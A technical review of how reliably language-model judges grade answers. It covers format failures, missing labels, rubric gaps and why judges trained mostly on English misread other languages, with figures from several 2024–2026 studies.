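Recovering the missing labels would not have made these judges good. Phi-4-mini matched the human label on 25.7% of all verdicts, or about 41% of the valid ones, whereas a program that always answered "tie" would have matched 47.7%. GPT-4o mini followed the format almost perfectly and still matched only 46.6%. Part of the problem was that judges used the tie label much less than people did. People called 92.5% of the Yoruba pairs equally safe, but GPT-4o mini almost always picked a side and was right on 6% of them. (Only one person labelled each pair before a review, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable.)

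### Right answers in the wrong format

Models distilled on reasoning traces have particular trouble following formats because they tend to write out their working before the answer. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) had ten open models answer eight benchmarks in English and in Bengali translation. This is indirect evidence about judges, since the models were answering questions rather than grading.

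The prompt required a fixed answer line. A strict scoring program accepted only responses that began with the right answer, and counted a response as a format failure if it didn't begin with any valid option. A GPT-based judge separately decided whether each response was right, regardless of format.

| Model | English format failures (%) | English, strict scoring (%) | English, judge (%) | Bengali format failures (%) | Bengali, strict scoring (%) | Bengali, judge (%) |
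|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 49.4 | 45.8 | 93.5 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 14.0 | 75.0 | 90.8 | 21.2 | 51.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.9 | 89.5 | 85.6 | 24.7 | 59.9 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 19.0 | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 17.0 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 11.2 | 32.8 |

In English, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got the best score of the ten models from the judge but the second-worst from the strict program. It broke the format far more often than the 14-billion-parameter version, so the extra size didn't help. Reasoning training isn't the only cause of format errors, since Mistral 7B, which wasn't trained for reasoning, broke the format most often.

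Format failures also distorted the comparison between languages. The larger DeepSeek model seemed to do 18 points better in Bengali than in English under strict scoring, but did 6 points worse by the judge's scoring. Qwen2.5 72B seemed to lose 30 points in Bengali under strict scoring, but only 9 by the judge's. The judge wrongly rejected many short answers on English HellaSwag that matched the key, but the DeepSeek result holds without that benchmark.

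Reasoning models can follow a format when they have enough tokens to finish and the parser searches where they put their verdict. Laddha and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and used a parser that searched first for a verdict in a marked box. In these tests, Phi-4-reasoning gave a readable verdict every time and Phi-4-mini-reasoning did so 98.3% of the time.

### What missing labels do to a score

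Missing labels bias a score if they are more common among wrong answers than among right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The judge makes no mistakes on the answers it labels, but it returns no label for 80 of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. If the researcher excludes those 100 answers, the chatbot's score is

580 / 900 = 64.4%

instead of the true 60%. Counting the missing labels as wrong gives 580 / 1,000 = 58%, which is also incorrect. Excluding them would have been harmless if the judge had failed equally often on right and wrong answers, for example on 60 right and 40 wrong ones. Here it failed on 20% of the wrong answers and about 3% of the right ones.

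A researcher who doesn't know how many of the 100 missing answers are right can still report bounds. The score would be 58% if all of them were wrong and 68% if all were right, so it must lie in that range. If a rival chatbot scores 62%, the researcher can't tell from these labels which chatbot is better.

Studies handle missing labels differently. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, scores an answer as zero if grading fails. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, retries unreadable grades and reports any that remain as evaluation failures. Laddha and colleagues count unreadable verdicts as errors but drop unreadable scores when they correlate a judge's scores with a reference. Dropping these scores may make the weakest judges look better than they are, because models below a billion parameters produced most of them.

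### Valid labels from the wrong criterion

Laddha and colleagues also tested whether changing the grading style could alter verdicts that should depend only on the final answer. They added one of six personas before the usual prompt for five judges. The "lenient" persona included an instruction to give partial credit for partly correct reasoning, which conflicted with the prompt's instruction to look only at the final answer. The judges also had no way to give partial credit, because they could answer only "Correct" or "Incorrect".

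With ten tokens, the lenient persona cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, but Qwen3 14B's only from 89.5% to 89.4%. Laddha and colleagues found that Llama had begun to accept wrong answers with plausible working. If this caused all its extra errors, Llama accepted roughly another third of the wrong answers. All of those labels were valid, so the instruction-following rate would not have revealed the errors.

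The "strict" persona told the judge to penalize missing steps and to lower the score if uncertain. When Phi-4-mini could reason at length, this persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because the model's reasoning led it to reject correct answers. When the model was limited to ten tokens, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

Size doesn't fully explain which models resisted the personas. When it gave ten-token verdicts, Qwen3 4B was slightly more accurate with each of the six personas than with none. Ignoring the persona was the right response only because the persona contradicted the task. A researcher who wants lenient grading needs a judge that will follow that instruction, and the test can't show whether Qwen3 14B would.

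Judges can also apply the same clear criterion with different strictness. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) describes training runs in which GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the same responses. The runs discarded about a quarter of 25,600 responses because the judges disagreed, and GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One rubric required a physiology answer to name the hormone motilin and mention the related "migrating motor complex". The response named only the hormone, and the judges penalized the omission to different degrees. The difference in ratings is too one-sided to be random, but without trusted labels it doesn't prove that GPT-4o mini was wrong.

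Another check is whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes fitting a formula that predicts the overall verdict from those scores, then calculating the share of variation in the verdicts that the formula explains. A share of 1 would mean that the criteria fully determine the verdict. In earlier work that it cites, the share ranged from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. The DeepSeek judge seems to have made little use of its criterion scores in reaching its verdicts, although a judge that gives almost everything the same overall score can also get a low share. The highest share came from a provider's cheaper model, so a low price doesn't imply this failure.

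### When the rubric is at fault

A judge sometimes seems to disobey a rubric that doesn't determine the answer. If a rubric requires answers to be safe and concise, and one answer is safer while the other is shorter, either choice is consistent with the rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that better reasoning helps a judge apply the rubric's rules but can't supply a trade-off the rubric leaves out.

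In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam essays. All the graders gave similar scores on ten of the essays. The official rubric combines the final answer with the quality of the reasoning, but it has no rule for essays that reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

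On these essays, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range of the two generous examiners, regardless of size or price. Only GPT-5.4 nano came close to the strict examiner, and it did so inconsistently. A researcher who treated the majority's grade as correct would count a strict judge as failing to follow instructions, when the problem is a sentence missing from the rubric.

Judges that aren't given a rubric use their own criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 wrong judgments by three large or widely used models comparing long research reports. In 63.5% of them, the judge had relied on qualities that the benchmark's rubric didn't reward. In one case, all three preferred a report with newer sources and concrete test results, while the rubric gave a third of its weight to explaining why distillation works better than another training method.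 The judges don't seem to have seen the rubric, so these errors reflect their default criteria rather than a failure to follow instructions.

A complete rubric can make the judge's capability almost irrelevant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges with little reasoning gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained, which fits the earlier finding that small judges do well when given a reference answer.

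### Explanations that support the wrong label

Asking a judge to explain its verdict seems a natural way to expose hidden failures. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supports its verdict. For example, a judge might reject a program after arguing that it meets every requirement. GPT-4o looks only for such contradictions and doesn't assess the program.

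Such contradictions seem to be rare. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read 390 explanations from their judges, without the question or the answers, and say which verdict each one supported. When the judge was wrong, readers identified the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the correct verdict 2% of the time. They flagged reasoning that contradicted its conclusion in only 1.8% of cases. Most wrong labels therefore came with an explanation that supported them, so a consistency check would have missed them.

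Small judges may contradict themselves more often than large ones. In an automatic check, explanations from Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B implied the judge's own verdict 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the check's results matched human readers' judgments on only 54% to 95% of explanations, depending on the judge, so some of this difference may come from errors in the check.

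### What retries, constrained output and shorter rubrics can fix

A retry sends the item to the judge again after a visible failure. *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, allows up to three retries per call. If failures were random, a judge that fails on 6% of attempts would leave about 0.02% of labels missing after two retries. In practice, the same difficult items tend to fail repeatedly. At temperature zero, the second output should match the first, so the researcher may have to change the prompt or raise the token limit. Retries don't correct valid but wrong labels, because those labels don't trigger a retry.

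Constrained output prevents most format errors. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format, so the judge can only produce, say, "A", "B" or "Tie". *GIM* uses this method with all five of its judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to eliminate parsing failures. However, a judge that would have rambled or declined to answer now has to choose a label, which can hide the failure. An "unable to judge" option reduces that risk. Constraints don't help if the token limit cuts off the output, and a format that puts the verdict first leaves the judge no room to reason before giving it.

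Shorter rubrics help when the full instructions don't fit in the judge's context window. *RubriX* (2026) found that a Qwen3 8B judge with a window of about 32,000 tokens could fit at most 20 score levels of 1,500 tokens each. Most rubrics are much shorter, and splitting them by criterion is less certain to help. Mikhailov and colleagues found that using a separate call for each criterion left average agreement with people almost unchanged without explanations and lowered it slightly with them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a Gemini judge was 1.4 points more accurate when given the whole rubric than when it judged one criterion at a time.

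Splitting the grading into criteria also keeps the total score consistent with its parts if the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet and a program adds up the score, as in *BLUEX v2*. The judge can still misread a criterion or apply it too generously. To catch that, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using trusted labels to report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers on each criterion. A judge with 90% accuracy overall might still accept every answer that lacks a required citation, and only the error rates for that criterion would show it.

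## Why do models trained mostly on English misread other languages?

A model trained mostly on English has too little training data in most other languages to learn how their words are used, so it tends to interpret unfamiliar words using meanings from a better-represented language. Some apparent misreadings are only formatting errors, but in the Bengali tests the models still did worse than in English when the judge ignored format. Most of the evidence for the several possible causes comes from tasks other than grading.

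### Little text to learn from

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports that it is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili, a ratio of roughly 3,400 to 1, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili. At that ratio, if an English word appears 34,000 times, an equally common Swahili word appears about ten times. Ten examples may be enough for a model to learn roughly what a word refers to, but probably not whether it is affectionate or insulting.

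*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text into other languages and back again. The leading open models scored above 88 on a scale of translation quality for languages with plenty of training text, and below 50 for low-resource ones. A model's comprehension could be better than these scores suggest, because a round trip also tests writing, and a judge only has to read the language.

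The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. *SWORD* (2026) tested whether models reject false statements, which is a large part of what a judge does. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary questions did up to 28 points worse in East Asian languages than in Western ones, even though Chinese and Japanese have plenty of text. That is a relative fall of 49%, which implies a drop from about 57% to 29%.

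### Words cut into fragments

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the vocabulary of tokens from the strings that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while words in other languages are split into pieces.

The Swahili word "hatutawaambia" means "we will not tell them" and is made up of ha-tu-ta-wa-ambia (not, we, will, them, tell). A vocabulary built mainly from English might split it into hat-ut-awa-amb-ia, which begins with an English word and isolates none of the meaningful parts. The model then has to learn what the whole sequence means from its few appearances in the training data. Splitting words this way also produces more tokens, so a judge with a short context window loses more of a long answer.

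The harm from word fragmentation is hard to separate from the harm from scarce training data, because the languages with the most fragmented words usually also have the least training text. The effect of fragmentation on evaluation labels is inferred from how models work.

### Processing that leans on English

A model passes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token only from the output of the last one. A technique called the logit lens applies that prediction step to the output of an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

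*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2. When the correct next word was Chinese, for example, the middle layers gave its English equivalent more probability than the Chinese word, and the model switched to Chinese only in the last layers. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent concepts, not English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. Llama 2 is an extreme case, since almost 90% of its training text was English, according to *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026). That paper also cites Schut and colleagues (2025), who found that key decisions in multilingual models are made in a representation closest to English, whatever the input language.

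Zhang and colleagues found no sign that Qwen2.5 3B goes through English when it processes Swahili. They gave it 27 pairs of English and Swahili prompts about social groups and looked for each group's English name in the model's predictions as it processed the Swahili prompt. On average, the English name never ranked higher than about 40,000th among some 150,000 tokens. The predictions for the two languages also grew further apart through the middle and late layers, which suggests that the model processes the languages separately.

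However, this is weak evidence against the idea that the middle layers lean toward English. The logit lens shows the word a model would predict next, not the word it is processing. In Wendler and colleagues' tests, the next word was the answer itself, so an English version of it could be expected to appear. The word after the name of a social group is usually not that name, so the lens could miss an English version of it. Zhang and colleagues call their result preliminary, partly because the model is so small.

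Relying on English often helps a model apply what it learned from English text to a question in Hindi. But it causes errors when an English word and its translation have different ranges of meaning. Badanin and colleagues give the example of the French "cravate", which means a necktie. The English "tie" can also mean a cord or a fastening, and a model that gave "cravate" this wider meaning wrote a French sentence in which someone pulls a horse's saddle with a necktie.

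### False friends

False friends are words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, unlike true cognates, which share a meaning. "Gift", for example, means "present" in English and "poison" in German. Bilingual readers also find false friends difficult and take longer to process them.

Models have an additional problem with false friends, because words spelled the same in two languages usually get the same token, and so the same starting representation. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) tested this with small Dutch-English models. When false friends had a separate vocabulary entry for each language, their representations in the two languages were less alike, as they should be given their different meanings. Ordinary multilingual models have one entry for both words and must infer the language from context.

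*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, StingrayBench. The name comes from "pagi", which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. Native speakers wrote 446 false-friend items and 259 true-cognate items for four language pairs: English-German, Chinese-Japanese, Indonesian-Malay and Indonesian-Tagalog. To make a false-friend item, one speaker wrote a correct sentence, such as the Indonesian for "This morning, I feel so happy". A second speaker translated it into Tagalog, then replaced the Tagalog word for "morning" with "pagi", which turned the sentence into nonsense about a stingray.

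In one task, models chose the more sensible of the two sentences or said that both were fine. In the other, they judged whether a single sentence used the word correctly.

Many models did very well on true cognates, and several, including GPT-4o mini, scored at least 90%. Most were close to chance on false friends. The contrast is a little misleading, because a model that accepted every sentence would score perfectly on true cognates without understanding the sentences. Some of the models may have accepted sentences too readily, which would also be a serious fault in a judge.

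Cahyawijaya and colleagues report a bias towards languages with more training text. This is not quite a bias towards English meanings, since only one of their four language pairs includes English. The models showed little bias on false friends because they did about equally badly in both languages. On true cognates, the largest mT0 model favoured the language with more training text, while the Llama 3 models and BLOOMZ favoured the one with less. The best evidence of an English advantage is that several larger models handled English-German false friends better than those in the other pairs.

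Among the models tested, which ranged from 0.3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones understood true cognates much better and with less bias. Size also helped somewhat with false friends in most language pairs, but not in Indonesian-Malay. Models did worse on that pair than on Indonesian-Tagalog, although training sets generally contain more Malay than Tagalog. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest that Indonesian and Malay are so similar that the surrounding words give few clues to which language a sentence is in.

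Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, found a similar reliance on spelling in five public models. The models often scored below chance on false friends between English and Spanish, French or German when they saw the words without a sentence. Random guessing would have scored about chance, so the matching spelling must have misled them.

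### Word meanings in newer models

Badanin and colleagues tested 16 models, including several from 2025, in nine languages. They took the 100 English words with the most meanings and had GPT-4o translate them. Each model then had to give exactly five meanings for each translated word. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the meanings with dictionary entries and rejected those it couldn't find. The table shows the share of meanings it rejected for ten of the models.

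| Model | Parameters | Average of nine languages (%) | German (%) | Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 41.4 | 32.8 | 53.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 34.2 | 26.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 28.3 | 17.0 | 35.2 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 25.8 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 235 billion | 24.0 | 19.4 | 26.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 8 billion | 23.6 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
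| GPT-4.1 | Not stated | 23.5 | 17.4 | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | 23.3 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 21.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 19.7 | 12.2 | 27.4 |

In these figures, only the differences between models are informative. They are not error rates for normal use, because even a lexicographer would have to invent two meanings for a word that has only three. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did much better than the 8-billion-parameter one, but Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, matched GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Training text seems to matter at least as much as size.

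About 70% of the rejected meanings appeared in English dictionaries, which Badanin and colleagues take as evidence of interference from English. Some of these matches are probably coincidental because they chose words with as many English meanings as possible, which gives an invented meaning a fair chance of matching one. The dictionary check is also imperfect. Gemini agreed with native speakers 77% of the time, and the rejection rate for Spanish was about twice that for Portuguese in most models, which may be due more to the Spanish dictionary than to the models.

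### Learning from an English-heavy teacher

It is reasonable to expect a teacher that misreads Swahili to produce a student that does too, since students inherit systematic mistakes. But the table doesn't show a simple decline from teacher to student. Qwen3 8B learned from larger Qwen3 models, possibly including the 235-billion-parameter one, yet Gemini rejected 21.2% of its meanings and 24.0% of the larger model's. Badanin and colleagues left out responses without five distinct meanings, which may have made the smaller model look better. They also tested only word meanings, so their results don't show how a distilled judge compares with its teacher when both grade answers in Hindi.

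*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) studied what makes a model a good teacher for languages other than English. Ten models generated training examples in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese, and the team trained 240 student models on them. Each teacher's score, where 0 is average, combines the quality of its examples with its students' results on tests of cultural knowledge, mathematics and human preferences.

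Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 0.73, followed by Aya Expanse 32B at 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.14, below Gemma 3 4B at 0.47. Miranda and colleagues conclude that size does not significantly predict how well a model teaches, but with only nine models of known size, their analysis could easily miss a real effect. Within families, the larger model scored higher every time. Gemma 3 rose from 0.47 to 0.60 to 0.73 as it grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 rose from −0.36 to 0.14. A larger teacher therefore probably helps, but less than choosing one from a family with good multilingual training.

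A good teacher model in one language can be a poor one in another. GPT-4o mini ranked first of the ten teachers for German but eighth for Arabic. When the best teacher is unknown, Miranda and colleagues recommend one from the student's own model family, if it is competent in the language. For languages with less text, they suggest having the teacher answer existing prompts, or prompts translated from English, instead of writing new ones. They trained the students as general-purpose models, so the advice may not fully apply to distilled judges.

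Training on English examples can help a model with a narrow task in another language. In *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose the more relevant of two passages. They scored it by how high the first relevant passage came in the resulting ranking, with 100 meaning always first. For Arabic queries and passages, the score was 30 before training, 55 after training on English examples alone, and 58 after training on Arabic ones. Training on a mix of languages gave only about 46. English training therefore achieved about 90% of the gain from Arabic training, though the Arabic texts were machine-translated from English, which may have made the transfer easier.

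The benefit was smaller when the query and the passages were in different languages. In that case, English training gave about 70% of the gain from training on the right language pair, and mixed-language training did very slightly better. Mao and colleagues also found a weak link between ranking performance and how many words a query shares with its relevant passages. A judge that relies on shared words loses that clue when the languages differ, and false friends can mislead it.

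### From a misread word to a wrong label

Liu and colleagues describe a misreading that can be followed all the way to the label. The task was to report on the highest-grossing Chinese films, and the judges had to choose between two reports. Both reports gave one film's takings as 154.46 yi yuan. A yi is 100 million, so the amount is

154.46 × 100 million = 15.446 billion yuan, or about $2.1 billion.

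This is the real figure for *Nezha 2*, released in January 2025. Qwen3-235B misread "yi" as "billion" and arrived at $21.5 billion. It labeled the figure fabricated, citing that it was more than five times what *Avatar* had earned, and chose the other report. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake. Both models rejected the report that scored higher on the rubric, 46.4 against 38.9.

The error was entirely the judges'. They were also inconsistent, since they did not flag the same figure in the report they preferred. Liu and colleagues classify the case as a knowledge gap because the judges lacked information about the film's success. The misread unit seems more important, since $2.1 billion would not have looked impossible beside *Avatar*'s earnings. A shortage of Chinese text is an unlikely cause, at least for Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company. English has no single word for 100 million,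 so the model may have made the mistake while converting the number into English, but nobody examined its internal processing.

In the second case, the model missed a difference in tone. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete the same sentences in English and Swahili, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of completions meant the same. One English completion about age was "they're still learning", and the Swahili one was "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness"). Claude labelled the pair as similar, but a native speaker labelled it as different because "utoto" is much harsher.

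That label counts toward the study's main measure, how often the models express the same attitude in both languages. The native speaker checked 200 pairs and disagreed with Claude on about ten. If Claude had missed a difference in all ten, the true rate of similar pairs would be about five points lower than the reported 44%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the direction of the disagreements. Another Swahili speaker might also have found "utoto" milder.

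These cases show that a misread word can produce a wrong label, but not how often it does. StingrayBench and the test of word meanings measure misreading but not its effect on grades. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring that effect. They tested Claude on social media posts that already had labels. Its accuracy at deciding whether a post described a source of stress was 90.3% in English and 82.3% in Swahili translation, so its error rate nearly doubled. They consider this gap a conservative estimate, but it could equally be too large, because they used unchecked machine translations, and a bad translation can remove the detail that the label depends on.

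### Relevance signals inside the model

A model can read a text correctly and still give it the wrong label. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity indicates relevance better than the label it writes. They used six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. For each query and passage, they recorded the activity of every layer just before the model began its answer, then trained a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the human label from that activity.

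On English search results from 2020, the probes were clearly better than the written labels for three of the models. When passages were labelled as relevant or not, Llama 3.1 8B's written labels had a kappa of 0.19 with the human labels, and its probe reached 0.35. The probe raised kappa from 0.24 to 0.38 for Aya Expanse 8B and from 0.19 to 0.33 for Gemma 3 4B. For Qwen2.5 7B, the written labels were slightly better than the probe. The probes did better partly because they were trained on human labels and so learned how strict the assessors were, while the models had only a prompt. Of Aya's readable labels, 37% were the top grade, which the assessors gave to only 6% of passages.

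Bernardelle and colleagues then trained probes in seven languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. A probe trained in one language still detected relevance in the others, but less well than one trained in the language itself. This suggests that models represent relevance in partly the same way across languages. The team compared the internal signal with the written label only on the English data, so the study doesn't establish which is better in other languages.

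The written labels in the seven-language test could be much better. Half of the passages were relevant, but Aya called 95% of the ones it labelled relevant, so at most about 58% of its labels can have been right. Aya did very well on word meanings, however, and it was too generous in English as well, so its poor labels probably have more to do with how it uses the scale than with misreading the language.

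## Does a larger or multilingual judge treat languages more evenly?

Larger judges are usually more accurate when scores are averaged over many languages, but there is little evidence that size alone makes them treat languages more evenly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters brought no steady gain. Multilingual training looks more promising, although most tests of it measure average accuracy rather than evenness.

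A judge treats languages evenly if it gives the same verdict on the same answer in any language. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly in both German and Telugu. The judge never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 3% of the right answers in German and 15% in Telugu. The chatbot then scores 77.6% in German and 68% in Telugu, and its developer will try to fix a weakness in Telugu that doesn't exist. The same judge could still compare two chatbots in Telugu reasonably well, because it would mark both down by about the same proportion.

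### The same answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for this kind of unevenness using parallel data, meaning the same questions and answers in several languages. They used five data sets, covering 25 languages in all, and five judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 32B. Each judge marked answers as correct or incorrect in one test and graded them from 1 to 5 in another. Fu and Liu treated a judge's verdicts in each language as a separate annotator's, then calculated Fleiss' kappa between the languages.

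The reported average kappa is about 0.3, but the listed values are lower, averaging 0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. On the verdicts, GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.17, so the more capable model was twice as consistent by this measure.

Size made less difference. Fu and Liu found no steady trend across versions of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion-parameter version was more consistent than the largest. Aya Expanse 32B beat its smaller version, but only slightly on translations.

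Fu and Liu also conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly improve consistency, but their figures leave room for doubt. Aya Expanse 32B had an average kappa of 0.27 on the verdicts, the same as Qwen2.5 72B and well above Llama 3.3 70B at 0.16. Multilingual training may explain why Aya did this well at less than half the size of the other two, although the three models differ in many other ways.

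Consistency was worst in low-resource languages. Llama's verdicts on mathematics answers in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English only at chance level (kappa = 0.002). For questions about a passage, the judges' verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with their verdicts in English at kappas of 0.30 to 0.61.

### What a low kappa means when every answer is right

Fu and Liu used only correct answers in these tests, taken from each data set's reference answers, because equivalent wrong answers in many languages are hard to obtain. A perfect judge would therefore accept every answer, and kappa is a poor measure of a judge that accepts nearly all of them.

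Take a judge that accepts 97% of right answers in each of two languages, with its mistakes falling on unrelated items. It accepts an answer in both languages 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of the time and rejects it in both 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time, so its verdicts agree on 94.2% of answers. Chance agreement is the same 94.2%, which gives

kappa = (0.942 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0

This judge is right 97% of the time in both languages, but its kappa is no higher than an annotator would get by ignoring the answers.

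GPT-3.5 was close to this case on questions about a passage, with an accuracy of 97.7% and a kappa of 0.14. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the overall share of each verdict, so the raw agreement between an average pair of languages can be calculated from the accuracy and the kappa. The agreement columns below come from that calculation.

| Task | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 kappa | GPT-3.5 agreement (%) | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | GPT-4o kappa | GPT-4o agreement (%) |
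|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 0.37 | 90.8 |
| Mathematics | 74.5 | 0.19 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 0.24 | 80.5 |
| Translation | 94.2 | 0.13 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 0.17 | 79.8 |
| Dialogue | 83.5 | 0.21 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 0.37 | 79.8 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 0.17 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o has a higher kappa than GPT-3.5 on all five tasks, but GPT-3.5 more often gave the same verdict in two languages on passage questions and translations. GPT-4o's advantage is real on mathematics and summaries, where it also gave the same verdict much more often.

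Kappa is still useful here because it measures whether a judge rejects the same answers in each language. When GPT-3.5 rejected an answer about a passage in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only about 16% of the time, compared with about 42% for GPT-4o. More of GPT-4o's rejections therefore seem to be due to the answer itself. Fu and Liu suggest that GPT-4o applies stricter standards, and some of the reference answers may deserve to fail.

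The objection to kappa doesn't explain every judge's low score. Llama 3.3 accepted only 54% of the reference translations, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The study's lack of wrong answers is a bigger problem than its choice of statistic. A judge that accepted everything would have perfect accuracy and agreement, so the study can't detect a judge that is too lenient in Telugu. Researchers would need both right and wrong answers in every language to do that.

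To reduce inconsistency, Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among the three open judges. The vote had a higher kappa than the least consistent judge in eight of ten comparisons, but a higher kappa than the most consistent judge in only two. Anyone who knows which judge is most consistent will therefore usually do better to use it alone.

In the same study, asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on passage questions, but adding a more detailed rubric to that prompt lowered kappa to 0.22.

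### A million scores from four judges

GPT-4o was the only judge in that prompt experiment. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine prompting strategies on four open judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and a compressed version of Qwen2.5 72B. They collected about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5 in 27 languages, 18 of which they class as low-resource. Most of the answers were again reference answers. The main exception was 12,565 machine translations that people had also scored, involving 11 African languages.

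Mehrabi and colleagues raise the same objection to kappa and mostly compare average scores instead. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting strategy 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, so a strategy's effect depended heavily on the judge.

Language explained 4.3% of the variation in scores overall. On the translation task it explained 32.5%, but only 3.0% after excluding the machine translations, whose quality does differ between languages. On the other three tasks it explained 1% to 3%. These low figures are mild evidence of even treatment, but average scores were above 4.5 for reference translations and answers to questions, which left little variation for language to explain.

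The judges differed most clearly in how their scores changed when the grading instructions were translated into the language of the answer. Compared with a plain English prompt, the translated instructions raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. The two Qwen judges' averages fell by 0.20 and 0.10.

With the plain English prompt, Gemma scored reference answers to questions only 2.29 out of 5 on average, but under every other strategy its scores were within the other judges' range. Gemma's gain with the translated prompt therefore seems to be one that almost any change would have produced.

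Aya's loss is harder to dismiss. Its average fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so the Yoruba prompt may have been poor. But with the same prompt, the Qwen judges' Yoruba scores barely changed and Gemma's rose.

The next table shows how evenly each judge scored the languages. Variation is the standard deviation of a judge's average scores across languages, divided by their mean, for translations and summaries together, so a lower value means more even scores. The correlations are with human scores for the African machine translations. The English prompt in this table also included an instruction not to mark an answer down for being in another language.

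| Judge | Variation, English prompt | Variation, translated prompt | Correlation with people, English prompt | Correlation with people, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.080 | 0.186 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
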